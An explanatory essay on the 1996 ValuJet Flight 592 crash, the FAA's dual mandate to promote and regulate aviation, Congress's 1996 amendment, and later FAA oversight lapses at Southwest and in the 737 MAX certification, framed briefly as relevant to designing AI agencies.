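# ValuJet Flight 592, the FAA's Promotional Duty and the Design of AI Agencies

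## The crash and the FAA's two duties

ValuJet Flight 592, a scheduled passenger flight from Miami to Atlanta, crashed in the Florida Everglades on May 11, 1996, killing all 110 people on board. Five months later, at the request of Transportation Secretary Federico Peña, Congress amended the law that had required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. A legal instruction that gives one agency both jobs is usually called a dual mandate. Governments face the same design question with artificial intelligence, where some public bodies must both advance the technology and test or regulate it.

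### Why aviation had a government promoter

American airlines in the 1920s were small and short of money. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they could not have maintained the system of airways that the Post Office had organized for airmail. Congress therefore passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the federal government responsible for safety and for building and running the airways and their navigation aids. The act's stated purpose was to promote air commerce. This conflicted little with safety at the time, since the young industry needed working beacons and fewer crashes to find customers. Congress kept the two aims together in the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), whose title included the words "development and safety."

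By the 1950s the pressing problem was crowded airspace. The first jetliners were coming, and authority over flying was split. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, one federal board set the economic and safety rules for civil aviation, a separate body in the Commerce Department enforced safety rules and ran civil air traffic control, and the armed services had extensive operations of their own. Edward Curtis, a presidential adviser, proposed an independent aviation agency in May 1957. *Air Law*, a Michigan Law Review note on the resulting statute, credits two collisions between military and civilian aircraft within a month in 1958 with finally moving Congress to act.

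The U.S. Congress created the agency that became the FAA through the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, whose long title included the "regulation and promotion" of civil aviation. *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, an article in the magazine Flying, describes two duties. The first was to regulate air commerce so as to promote its "development and safety." The second was "promoting, encouraging, and developing" civil aeronautics, meaning non-military flying. Promotion was therefore a separate duty, but the industry's growth was also an aim of regulation, alongside safety.

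### From the hangar to the hold

ValuJet grew quickly, which a promoter of aviation might have welcomed. It began flying on October 26, 1993, with two DC-9s and eight daily flights. It had 22 aircraft by December 1994 and 52 at the time of the crash. These figures, and most of what follows, come from *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the final accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. A senior vice president who joined ValuJet in June 1994 told investigators that he had found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth." In early 1995 he and the company's president agreed to limit expansion to 18 to 21 new airplanes a year, which still meant nearly doubling the fleet.

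ValuJet's own hangars could handle only routine checks. The airline had contracts with 21 outside maintenance facilities, and three of them, including SabreTech in Miami, did its heavy maintenance. SabreTech in turn relied on outside labor suppliers, which employed 442 of the 587 people who logged hours on three ValuJet aircraft there in the spring of 1996. Only about a third of those 442 held a mechanic's license.

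The three aircraft were MD-80s that ValuJet had just bought. On two of them, most of the chemical oxygen generators had passed their 12-year service life, and ValuJet told SabreTech to replace them all. Each generator is a steel cylinder, about the length of a hand, that supplies oxygen to a passenger's emergency mask. Pulling the mask's cord removes a pin, which releases a spring-loaded hammer. The hammer strikes a small explosive cap, which starts a reaction in a sodium chlorate core. The core gives off oxygen for at least 15 minutes, and the shell can reach 500 °F.

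ValuJet's instructions required mechanics to put a safety cap over the firing mechanism of any generator that had not been used. SabreTech had no caps in stock. The contract apparently made ValuJet responsible for supplying them, but SabreTech never asked for any. The mechanics discussed taking the caps from the new generators but decided against it because those caps had to stay on until the last installation check. They removed about 144 generators, roughly 138 of them still live, and put most in cardboard boxes without caps. They were working 12-hour shifts seven days a week, and SabreTech owed ValuJet a $2,500 credit for each day an aircraft was late. Mechanics signed the cards certifying that they had done the job as written. One inspector knew about the missing caps and signed too, after a lead mechanic told him that the stores department would handle it.

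The boxes were mislabeled during an ordinary cleanup. Mechanics had attached green tags, which meant "repairable" at SabreTech, although the company's manual called for red ones. Someone then left the boxes in the shipping area without telling the staff there what was in them. A prospective customer was due to inspect the premises, so the director of logistics ordered the floor cleared. A stock clerk, who took the green tags to mean that the cylinders were empty, repacked them with some bubble wrap and labeled the boxes "aircraft parts." At his request, a colleague described the contents on the shipping ticket as empty oxygen canisters.

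ValuJet was not authorized to carry hazardous cargo, and its ramp agents were trained to recognize and refuse it, but nothing on the boxes gave them a reason to refuse these. On May 11 they loaded the five boxes into the forward hold of Flight 592 with three aircraft tires and did not tie anything down. One agent remembered hearing a "clink" as he loaded a box.

The NTSB established that the first generator went off between loading and the takeoff roll, but not exactly when. In its fire tests, two of the five attempts produced only a little smoke. In the last, with luggage packed around the boxes of generators and a tire, the ceiling of the mock hold reached about 2,000 °F in ten minutes and soon after passed the instruments' 3,200 °F limit.

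Flight 592 took off at about 2:04 p.m. Six minutes later the cockpit recorder picked up a noise, probably a tire bursting in the hold, and the captain asked what it was. Within 12 seconds she reported an electrical problem. Ten seconds after that, shouts of "fire" came from the cabin. The crew started back toward Miami while the fire damaged the wiring and control cables around the hold, and they seem to have become unable to throttle back the left engine. Just before 2:13 the aircraft turned steeply and dropped 6,400 feet in 32 seconds. Someone was still flying it, because it leveled off below 1,000 feet, pointing almost straight at the airport. Then it rolled to the right and hit the swamp at more than 400 knots. The NTSB thought it most likely that heat had destroyed the flight controls, though it could not rule out that smoke or heat had overcome the pilots in the last seven seconds.

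### What the FAA knew about ValuJet

FAA inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between its certification and the crash, but those overseeing the airline's maintenance never completed an inspection of SabreTech. One began a visit in January 1996 and left within hours to deal with another contractor. A different inspector, based in Miami, visited SabreTech every week to ten days but had 30 other certificate holders to watch. Two broader FAA inspections of the airline, one regional and one national, skipped all of its heavy-maintenance contractors.

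The FAA's Atlanta office, which supervised ValuJet, asked for more inspectors and did not get them. The staffing model did not account for a fast-growing carrier, and by its measure the office might even have had too many people. The FAA's principal operations inspector for ValuJet later testified that he had thought he had no right to ask the airline to slow down while it was meeting its requirements.

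On February 14, 1996, the aircraft maintenance division at FAA headquarters finished an internal review of ValuJet, prompted by two recent accidents and an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The staff counted 46 regulatory violations since 1993, 20 of them still open. They also found weaknesses in the FAA's own surveillance, including no inspections of the airline's structural inspection program in 1994 and 1995. Their first recommendation was to consider immediate recertification, which would have made ValuJet prove again that it was fit to operate. Neither ValuJet nor the Atlanta office saw the document before the crash, although a staff member passed its main concerns on to Atlanta. The division's manager said he had personally handed a copy to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he had not known of it.

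The FAA acted on its concerns about ValuJet but stopped short of recertifying the airline. On February 22 it began a 120-day special inspection, and a week later the FAA's three principal inspectors for ValuJet wrote to the company that it seemed to lack the structure to handle its growth. They froze its lists of approved airports and aircraft, which in effect stopped the expansion. The NTSB approved of the measure but thought it came too late. By May 1 the FAA had carried out 306 inspections under the program but had still not visited SabreTech or any other heavy-maintenance contractor.

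In the days after the crash, Peña and the FAA's administrator, David Hinson, publicly assured travelers that ValuJet was safe. On June 17 the FAA announced that the airline would stop flying, and the next day the FAA and ValuJet signed a consent order. In it the FAA stated that ValuJet had violated federal regulations in its maintenance and flight operations, and ValuJet agreed to pay $2 million toward the cost of the investigation. The airline resumed flights on September 30 with a much smaller fleet.

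The assurances look more like promotion than anything else in this record, but they are weak evidence of it. Officials who had let an airline keep flying had a reason to defend that decision, with or without a statutory duty to promote growth.

### The fire protection the FAA had declined to require

The holds on Flight 592 were "Class D" compartments. The FAA's *Class C and D Cargo Compartment Regulations* (2022) explains that a Class C hold has equipment to detect and suppress a fire, while a Class D hold relied on starving the fire of oxygen. That method does not work on burning oxygen generators, because they supply their own oxygen.

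The NTSB had doubted the design since 1981, after a fire aboard a Saudi airliner killed 301 people. The FAA responded in 1986 by requiring tougher compartment linings and limiting compartment size, but it did not require detectors. In February 1988, leaking hydrogen peroxide started a fire in the Class D hold of an American Airlines jet approaching Nashville, but everyone got out. That October the NTSB urged the FAA to require smoke or fire detection and extinguishing systems in every Class D hold.

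In August 1993, the FAA rejected a proposed rule that would have required the equipment. It estimated the cost at more than $350 million and found that the proposal failed the cost-benefit test in Executive Order 12291. Such a test compares a rule's expected costs with its expected benefits and assigns a dollar value to prevented deaths. The FAA also said the equipment would offer little protection against a very severe fire fed by illegally shipped oxidizers.

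This second argument had some merit. The NTSB itself accepted that a suppression system might not have put out the fire on Flight 592. But an alarm before takeoff would most likely have kept the aircraft on the ground, and an alarm in the air, with a system slowing the fire, would likely have given the crew time to land. The NTSB concluded that the aircraft "would likely not have crashed" if the FAA had followed the NTSB's 1988 advice. The FAA also had warnings about this cargo. It knew of five fires that oxygen generators had started between 1986 and 1994. After the first, which destroyed an empty DC-10 at a gate in Chicago, it sent airlines a notice that expired a year later.

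After the crash, the airlines' trade association offered to install detectors voluntarily. According to AviationPros' *Class D to C Conversions*, the FAA thought fire suppression was essential too. It proposed a rule in June 1997 and adopted it in the FAA's *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (1998), which also ended the Class D option for new aircraft types. Airlines had three years to convert their passenger fleets. FreightWaves' *U.S. Airlines Comply with FAA Cargo Hold Fire Detectors Requirement* reported that the rule cost the industry $300 million and that 3,154 of the 3,483 affected aircraft had the equipment. The $300 million works out to about $86,000 per affected aircraft and is not far from the total the FAA had thought too high in 1993. If the refit's only benefit was to prevent one crash the size of Flight 592, it cost about $2.7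 million per life saved. The result of the test therefore depended heavily on how likely the FAA thought such a crash was, and after May 1996 it could no longer treat the danger as remote.

### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB named three probable causes:

- SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the live generators properly.
- ValuJet failed to oversee its contract maintenance program.
- The FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in Class D holds.

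The NTSB also listed contributing factors. The FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's heavy maintenance or SabreTech, and had not responded adequately to the earlier generator fires. ValuJet had not made sure that its own staff and its contractors' staff knew about its ban on hazardous cargo and were trained accordingly. In *Valujet Crash Blame Falls Mostly On Lack Of Cargo Hold Safety*, a news report from the day of the NTSB's decision, Sherman presented these findings as blaming the FAA more than the airline, but the NTSB's wording does not rank the causes.

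The NTSB did not mention the promotional duty or the dual mandate in its analysis, findings, probable cause or recommendations. It attributed the FAA's lapses to an inflexible staffing model, overloaded inspectors, the lack of any explicit requirement to inspect an airline's contractors, and a shift of resources from hazardous materials to airport security. A habit of favoring the industry could have contributed to some of these, but the NTSB did not look for one. The 1993 refusal comes closest to showing such a habit, because the FAA weighed the cost to airlines against safety. But Executive Order 12291 applied to executive agencies generally, so the FAA would have had to apply the same test even without a promotional duty.

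Congress amended the law before these findings came out. The amended law dates from October 9, 1996. The NTSB opened its public hearing on the crash that November and adopted its report on August 19, 1997. In the report, the NTSB cited the new law once, in a footnote about passenger lists, for a separate part of the act on help for the families of crash victims.

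## What Congress changed in 1996 and the dispute over what it meant

Congress amended the FAA's two duties in section 401 of the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, headed "Elimination of dual mandate." The rest of the act dealt with airport grants, the FAA's budget and airport security, among other things. Section 401 changed section 40101(d) of federal aviation law, which lists matters that the FAA's administrator must consider to be in the public interest when regulating safety, and section 40104(a), which gives the administrator a direct duty to encourage aviation.

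### The old and new wording

The old wording below comes from *Flying* and from the Senate Commerce Committee's report on the Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization Act of 1996, the Senate's version of the bill.

| Provision | Before October 1996 | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40101(d), first item | No such item | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
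| 40101(d), aim of regulation | Regulating air commerce so as to promote "its development and safety" | Regulating air commerce so as to promote safety |
| 40101(d), civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" civil aeronautics | "encouraging and developing" civil aeronautics, "including new aviation technology" |
| 40104(a) | "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce" | "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |
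| 40104, heading | "Promotion of civil aeronautics and air commerce" | "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

Congress's most substantial change was to remove the industry's growth as an aim of regulation itself. It also ranked safety and security above the other items on the list, which previously had no stated order of importance.

The separate duty to foster civil aeronautics survived almost intact. Congress struck "promoting" but kept "developing" and "encouraging," which means nearly the same as "promoting," and it added new technology to the things the FAA should encourage. Under section 40104(a), the administrator must still encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Congress removed the development of air commerce from that duty by adding the words "safety of," but civil aeronautics includes the airlines, so the change probably made little practical difference.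 The drafters wrote out the section's new heading in full, so they did not simply overlook the word "Promotion" in it.

A bill summary in Voteview, a database of congressional votes, describes the act as repealing the administrator's duty to promote civil aeronautics (*104th Congress > House > Vote 1312*). This common reading is accurate only if "promote" means something that "encourage" and "develop" do not.

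### How the bill took shape and passed

On June 18, 1996, the day after the FAA announced that ValuJet would stop flying, Peña asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety and only safety." Senator Olympia Snowe of Maine, who quoted those words in the Congressional Record for October 3, 1996, had introduced a bill to carry out the request. The House committee's June version did not change the dual mandate, but Aviation Daily reported in September that a revised version would eliminate it.

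The idea may have reached the Senate before Peña spoke. The Commerce Committee unanimously adopted Oregon Senator Ron Wyden's amendment on the dual mandate, and the committee had approved its bill on June 13.

The House bill struck the promotion language in section 40104(a). The Senate bill kept the duty to encourage civil aeronautics but inserted "safety of," which the committee described as adding "an emphasis on safety." Negotiators from the two chambers settled the difference in a conference report, which contains the final agreed text of a bill and a statement of what the negotiators (the "managers") intended. According to that report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), they adopted the House's changes to section 40101(d) and the Senate's change to section 40104(a). They therefore chose not to adopt the House text that would have cut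 the direct duty further. The milder Senate wording was probably an amendment by Wyden, one of the strongest critics of the dual mandate, since the committee's report describes no other provision on the subject.

The House adopted the conference report by 218 votes to 198 on September 27, and the Senate followed by 92 to 2 on October 3. Neither count measures what members thought of the dual mandate, because the negotiators had also inserted a disputed labor provision. It restored the term "express carrier" to the Railway Labor Act, which governs labor relations at railroads and airlines. Senator Carl Levin complained in the Congressional Record that neither chamber's bill had contained it. Opponents argued that it would keep workers at Federal Express from forming unions locally. Supporters called it a technical correction because, in their view, Congress had dropped the term by mistake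 in a 1995 law.

The same provision almost certainly explains the narrow House margin. In the Congressional Record for September 27, 1996, Representatives Joseph Moakley and William Lipinski praised the aviation measures but urged members to reject the bill solely because of its labor provision. Moakley thought the bill would probably pass "without a negative vote" if that provision were removed. The House then voted 222 to 187 to take up the conference report, a split close to the final one.

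House opponents of the labor provision could vote against the bill in the hope of getting it back without the provision. Senators no longer had that option by October 3, because the House had effectively finished its work for the year. They first voted 56 to 39 to overrule the presiding officer, who had held that the provision did not belong in the conference report. Of the 39 senators on the losing side, 37 then voted for the bill.

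President Clinton did not mention the dual mandate in his *Statement on Signing the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996). He regretted the labor provision and welcomed the act's measures on security, airport funding and help for victims' families. He also expected a new advisory council to foster "an improved FAA-aviation industry partnership," although the law was supposed to distance the agency from the industry.

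### The case for a single mission

Snowe spoke of the FAA's "dual and dueling missions." Wyden argued more fully in the Congressional Record for October 2, 1996. He said the public relies on the FAA for safe flying as it relies on the Food and Drug Administration for safe food, and that building infrastructure for ever more air travel is not the FAA's fundamental job. He said the agency "should not have to choose between safety and promotion of the industry."

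The argument is strong even if no FAA official ever knowingly traded lives for airline profits. A promotional duty gives airlines a respectable reason to ask for leniency and gives cautious officials a lawful reason to wait. When the agency decides in an airline's favor, passengers cannot tell whether it based the decision on the evidence. A clear ranking of the agency's duties also gives legislators and crash victims' families a standard to hold it to.

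It is less clear that a single mission would have changed the FAA's handling of ValuJet. One inspector believed he had no authority to ask the airline to slow its growth, and section 401 did not give him any.

Congress also did not grant everything Peña had asked for. The enacted text makes safety the FAA's highest priority but leaves the agency with other priorities, although Snowe told the Senate that safety would now be "the sole mission of the agency."

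### What the managers said they meant

In a three-sentence explanation of section 401, the managers wrote that they had combined the two chambers' provisions "to clarify that the FAA's highest priority is safety and security." They did not intend the section to require "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions." They meant it to address "any public perceptions that might exist" that promoting air commerce could conflict with regulating safety.

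Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky, one of the bill's leading sponsors, repeated this almost word for word on the Senate floor but changed "perceptions" to "misconceptions." The managers had left open whether the conflict was real, but Ford's word implies that it was not.

Their position had a practical basis. The FAA runs air traffic control and pays for runways, control towers and radar. This work is necessary whether or not it is called promotion, and much of the spending on it also serves safety. Ford warned that many airports were already at or near capacity. He cited an FAA forecast that commuter and regional airlines, which had carried 53.7 million passengers in 1995, would carry 96.9 million in 2007. The same act authorized $2.28 billion in airport grants for 1997. If Congress had deleted every reference to developing aviation without moving these programs elsewhere, it could have left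 the FAA spending billions on work that no longer matched its stated purposes.

Public trust was also a legitimate aim, but a change meant only to improve the FAA's image could not resolve a real conflict of interest. The managers offered no argument that the conflict was imaginary.

Wyden had said that he wanted "the legislative history to be clear," and he described the FAA's old instructions as unacceptable. The official record therefore contains two accounts of the same section. Courts that consult such material usually give a conference statement more weight than one member's speech. The text also fits the managers' account better, since Section 401 did not move an office, create a procedure or take away a program. But the managers wrote only that the section did not *require* changes, so the FAA remained free to reorganize itself around its new first priority.

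### Schiavo's "change of slogan"

Before Congress finished the bill, some people already doubted that a change of wording alone would be enough. Analysts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up*, published two days after Peña's announcement, thought the FAA would need to change its culture as well as change on paper. The opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing after the crash had called for "real changes" and warned against "cosmetic changes."

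Mary Schiavo thought Congress had made only cosmetic changes. She was the Transportation Department's inspector general from 1990 until she resigned in July 1996, and she later represented crash victims' families as a lawyer. The PBS program Frontline interviewed her in September 2009 for its documentary *Flying Cheap*. In the transcript, FRONTLINE's *Mary E. Schiavo*, she agrees that the amendment was "just a change of slogan," made to get the FAA through a "public relations fiasco." As proof she cites a footnote that a ValuJet victim's family had found and brought to her.

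Schiavo recalled the footnote as a declaration by the FAA that it was replacing "promote" with "encourage" for "public consumption" and would go on working as before. The passage she had in mind is evidently the managers' statement, which differs from her version in several ways:

- Members of Congress wrote it, and it is an item in the main text of their explanation of the bill.
- The managers did not describe a switch from "promote" to "encourage." The law already contained "encouraging," and Congress left it there.
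- They disclaimed any intention to *require* changes, which is weaker than a promise by the FAA to make none.
- They also called safety and security the FAA's highest priority, which Schiavo left out.

Another Frontline article, FRONTLINE's *The Cozy Relationship*, quotes the statement almost exactly.

The misattribution matters most. The managers wrote those words, which show that Congress did not ask the FAA to change much. They would show the agency deceiving Congress if the FAA had written them. Schiavo was close to right on the substance, because the managers did say that they were responding to perceptions and that the FAA's functions could stay as they were.

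She also had a theory of why changing the wording would make little difference. In her account, the FAA descended from a Commerce Department office whose job was to build up the airlines, and its staff continued to think of themselves as the airlines' partners. "They might be good cheerleaders, but they're terrible cops," she said. She had spent six years investigating the agency and quarreling with it, so she was well informed but hardly neutral. If her theory is correct, it also weakens the case against the promotional duty itself, because an attitude that survived the duty's repeal may not have depended on the duty.

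### Kettl and the shortage of capacity

Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, thought the debate gave too much attention to the conflict between the FAA's two roles. In *Perspective on Airline Safety* (July 1996), he accepted that the conflict existed but considered two other pressures "far more important." Politicians hostile to regulation wanted the agency to intrude less, and the airlines were changing faster than the FAA could follow. ValuJet relied on a larger and looser network of contractors than any airline before it, and the FAA worked out how to apply its safety standards to such arrangements only after the crash. Kettl did not excuse the agency, whose administrator had admitted reacting too slowly, but put more of the blame on people who demanded "perfect safety at no cost."

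The NTSB's later findings about overloaded inspectors and unvisited contractors fit this explanation well, as do the Senate Commerce Committee's figures. The FAA's budget had fallen by $600 million over a few years and its workforce by 5,000, while the committee expected use of the air traffic control system to grow by 18 percent by 2002. Kettl's account explains less well why FAA headquarters did not act on a recommendation to consider recertifying ValuJet. The two explanations can overlap, since an agency that sees airlines as partners may not press hard for more inspectors.

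Kettl's argument, written before Congress had settled the wording of section 401, implies that no wording would have been enough. Other parts of the act came closer to addressing the problem. According to Senator John Kerry, it authorized $9.54 billion for the FAA in 1997, $1.39 billion more than the year before. Congress still had to appropriate the money before the FAA could spend it.

### Wyden's flight recorder

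Wyden illustrated the conflict with an imaginary FAA official who believes that better flight data recorders would greatly improve safety but be very expensive. Under the dual mandate, he said, the official would have to decide whether the safety benefits outweighed the cost to the aviation community. Wyden said this was "not the type of cost-benefit analysis I find acceptable."

The official would face the same dilemma without the word "promoting" in the statute, because the cost-benefit test came from a presidential order, as it had for the cargo holds. In September 1993 Clinton replaced that order with Executive Order 12866, which still requires agencies to determine that a rule's benefits justify its costs. If, for example, the new recorders cost $300 million and the FAA valued each prevented death at $3 million, the recorders would have to prevent about 100 deaths, or bring other benefits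 of equal value, to pass.

Recorders are an especially awkward case because they are useful only after a crash, when they help investigators find its cause. That may prevent later crashes, but nobody can say beforehand how many.

The amendment could still matter where the analysis leaves room for judgment. Officials have to estimate how likely a crash is, decide how to treat benefits that have no obvious price, and choose what to do when the totals are close. An executive order cannot override a statute, so an official who favored the recorders could now cite safety's place among the "highest priorities." An opponent could no longer cite the development of air commerce as a purpose of regulation, but could still cite the encouragement of civil aeronautics. The amendment strengthens the case for safety, but officials still have to choose, because Congress did not order the FAA to set safety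 rules without regard to cost.

The same act also made cost more important in FAA rulemaking. According to Voteview's summary, the FAA needed the transportation secretary's approval for any rule likely to cost $100 million or more in a year, except in emergencies. It also had to review rules costing $25 million or more a year within three years of issuing them. The Senate committee, which drafted the original provisions, expected its reforms "to reduce the level and nature of current FAA regulation." Ford also wanted the new advisory council, with members from across the aviation industry, to examine the FAA's cost-benefit analysis.

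After the amendment, the FAA continued to rely on the cost-benefit reasoning that Wyden had found unacceptable. In May 1997, seven months after Clinton signed the act, Government Executive's *Flight Safety Worth the Price* (1997) reported that Schiavo and a White House commission were both criticizing this reliance as a threat to passengers' safety.

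## How the FAA performed after the promotional duty was cut

If the promotional duty made the FAA lenient, the leniency should have faded after Congress weakened the duty in October 1996. Official inquiries since then allow an imperfect test. Because Congress did not abolish the duty, the later record cannot show how the FAA would behave without it. Investigators have tended to overlook the remaining duty. In 2008 a review panel appointed by the transportation secretary wrote that the FAA "has no competing purpose" (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues (2008), in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*).

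### Southwest Airlines and the word "customer"

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later issued an airworthiness directive ordering airlines to inspect older 737s repeatedly for cracks. Airlines must ground any aircraft that does not comply with such a directive.

On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed the inspections on dozens of its 737s, later counted as 46. It told the FAA the next day. The account of what followed comes mostly from *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008), the testimony of Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA supervisor who oversaw Southwest's maintenance encouraged the airline to report itself through a voluntary disclosure program, which spares an airline any penalty if it stops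 the violation at once and corrects the cause. Southwest reported that it was now complying. The supervisor knew this was untrue but let the aircraft keep flying.

Southwest's 46 aircraft made 1,451 more flights over eight or nine days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several landed at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When the airline finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five. By then, the aircraft had flown in violation of the directive for up to nine months and carried about six million people.

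The supervisor's superiors had ample warning. From 2005 on, the manager of the FAA's Southwest office repeatedly asked for reviews of the supervisor's conduct. One review found that he had sent the airline five mild letters when he should have opened enforcement cases. The regional office treated the dispute as a personality clash and prescribed team-building exercises. In 2006 an inspector who had reported to the supervisor left the FAA and, two weeks later, became the airline's manager for disclosures to the FAA. Another inspector, who had complained about the airline, lost his oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint against him that was never substantiated. The FAA transferred the supervisor to another office.

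He eventually confessed to FAA investigators. He had thought that, "politically," grounding the aircraft "would have negative consequences for the FAA." He did not mention the airline's profits or the growth of aviation.

Scovel's office, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, looked for causes beyond this one man. Its *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) concluded that FAA managers seemed to have fostered a culture in which airlines, rather than the flying public, were the "primary customer." The review traced this idea to the FAA's Customer Service Initiative, which defined customers as the people and companies that asked the agency for certificates and other services. The FAA announced the initiative in 2003, seven years after Congress cut the promotional duty. The agency was following ISO 9001, a quality-management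 standard that makes customer satisfaction a central aim. A habit of serving the industry could therefore enter the agency through ordinary management practice, even after Congress had removed the duty to promote it.

Stimpson and colleagues were less troubled by the initiative, which gave companies a way to appeal FAA decisions and which most airlines had rarely or never used. They thought it was useful but badly named, since a regulator's job is "to deliver obligations, not services." Transportation Secretary Mary Peters settled on a compromise, saying in remarks published by the Department of Transportation that the only customer that mattered in the end was the flying public.

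Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, explains what happened at the Southwest office better than promotion does. The panel saw a reason for it in how the FAA assigned its airline inspectors. Most of them worked with a single airline, often for years, whereas most regulators send each inspector to many companies. Scovel wanted the FAA to rotate its supervisors, but the FAA objected that this would uproot families and cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone. The panel preferred outside reviews of offices whose managers had been there for several years.

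Lack of staff is a weaker explanation here, because the Southwest office was also setting its priorities badly. It had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years and had not checked the airline's system for complying with directives since 1999, yet Scovel found inspectors spending time on low-risk matters, such as how the airline distributed its manuals. At five other large airlines, inspectors had failed to complete 938 of 3,541 planned inspections, and more than half of the missed inspections were in areas they had themselves marked as risky.

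The FAA could be strict when it chose. It ordered a national audit of compliance. In April 2008, days after a congressional hearing on Southwest, inspectors found faulty wiring work on 16 of 17 American Airlines jets. American grounded more than 350 aircraft and canceled 3,100 flights. The inspectors told the panel that the hearing had not influenced them, but nearly all the airline officials it interviewed thought it had. If the officials were right, a few weeks of political attention changed the FAA's conduct more than the 1996 amendment had.

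The effect did not last at Southwest. AviationPros' *'Diversion, Distraction and Power'* (2020) reported that a new inspector general's audit found the FAA had let the airline fly 17.2 million passengers on more than 150,000 flights in aircraft that did not meet safety standards. A later internal FAA review found mismanagement and weak oversight in the same office despite years of changes in its management and staff, which is evidence against blaming one supervisor.

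### The 737 MAX and delegation

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions.

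The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees who checked the design against federal rules on its behalf. The FAA once appointed and supervised such people individually, but by the time of the MAX, Boeing chose and managed them. Boeing also paid these "authorized representatives," although they were responsible to the FAA for their findings.

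Democratic staff of the House transportation committee investigated for 18 months and set out the results in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They documented several points at which information about MCAS failed to reach the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the condition "catastrophic." Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the test, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
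- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact." A representative agreed to the plan.
- In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who said yes did not know about the redesign.

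The staff acknowledged that not all of these failures to disclose information broke FAA rules. This strengthens the case against delegation, because better enforcement of the existing rules would not have brought out all the information. Boeing's own 2016 survey suggests why representatives kept quiet: 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

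FAA managers also overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, in one case over lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787, so delegation does not explain everything. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, many thought senior leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders." The committee's staff called the whole pattern regulatory capture. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee's Republicans called the report "partisan," though they too promised to work on the safety problems.

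Another factor was the FAA's decision to excuse the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots sort out several warnings at once. Boeing had argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive. The FAA did not need a promotional duty to weigh cost against safety equipment, either here or in the case of ValuJet's cargo holds.

The shortage of staff mattered indirectly. The FAA delegates work partly because it could never employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft. More specialists might have asked better questions about MCAS, but they would still have depended on Boeing to disclose its test results. Congress had also been pushing the FAA to delegate more, including in the FAA reauthorization act signed on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

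Congress reversed direction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must review critical design features before it delegates work on them. The FAA also approves individual representatives again, and the act forbids their employers to interfere with their work. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganization had reduced, but not eliminated, the chances for retaliation against its representatives. Unlike the 1996 change, which altered only what the FAA was supposed to value, these measures deal with who checks an aircraft and what they must be told.

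### Why flying became safer anyway

The best evidence in the FAA's favor is that far fewer people died. Stimpson and colleagues counted 506 deaths in fiscal year 1996, including those on ValuJet Flight 592. US airlines then carried somewhat under 600 million passengers a year, so the rate was 80 to 90 deaths per 100 million passengers. By 2008 they put the average at about 2.5. After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in February 2009, no US airline had an accident that killed more than one passenger until January 2025.

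The fall from 1996 looks steeper than it should, because three crashes that year each killed more than 100 people. The improvement is still real, and a defender of section 401 could credit the law with some of it, since an agency with safety as its highest priority oversaw the safest period in the history of American flying.

But the improvement began long before the amendment. The panel credited radar, pressurized cabins that let aircraft fly above most weather, and the switch to jets, which made engines about 50 times more reliable within a few years. Ground-proximity warnings, fire-resistant seats and simulators in which crews could practice emergencies came later. Flying also became safer in Europe, where section 401 did not apply.

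The panel particularly emphasized cooperation between the FAA and the airlines. It argued that when accidents were common, investigators could study them for patterns, but by the 2000s crashes were rare and almost every one was unique. The FAA therefore needed to hear about the small failures that come before a crash. Usually only the people involved know of these failures, and they will not report them if they expect punishment.

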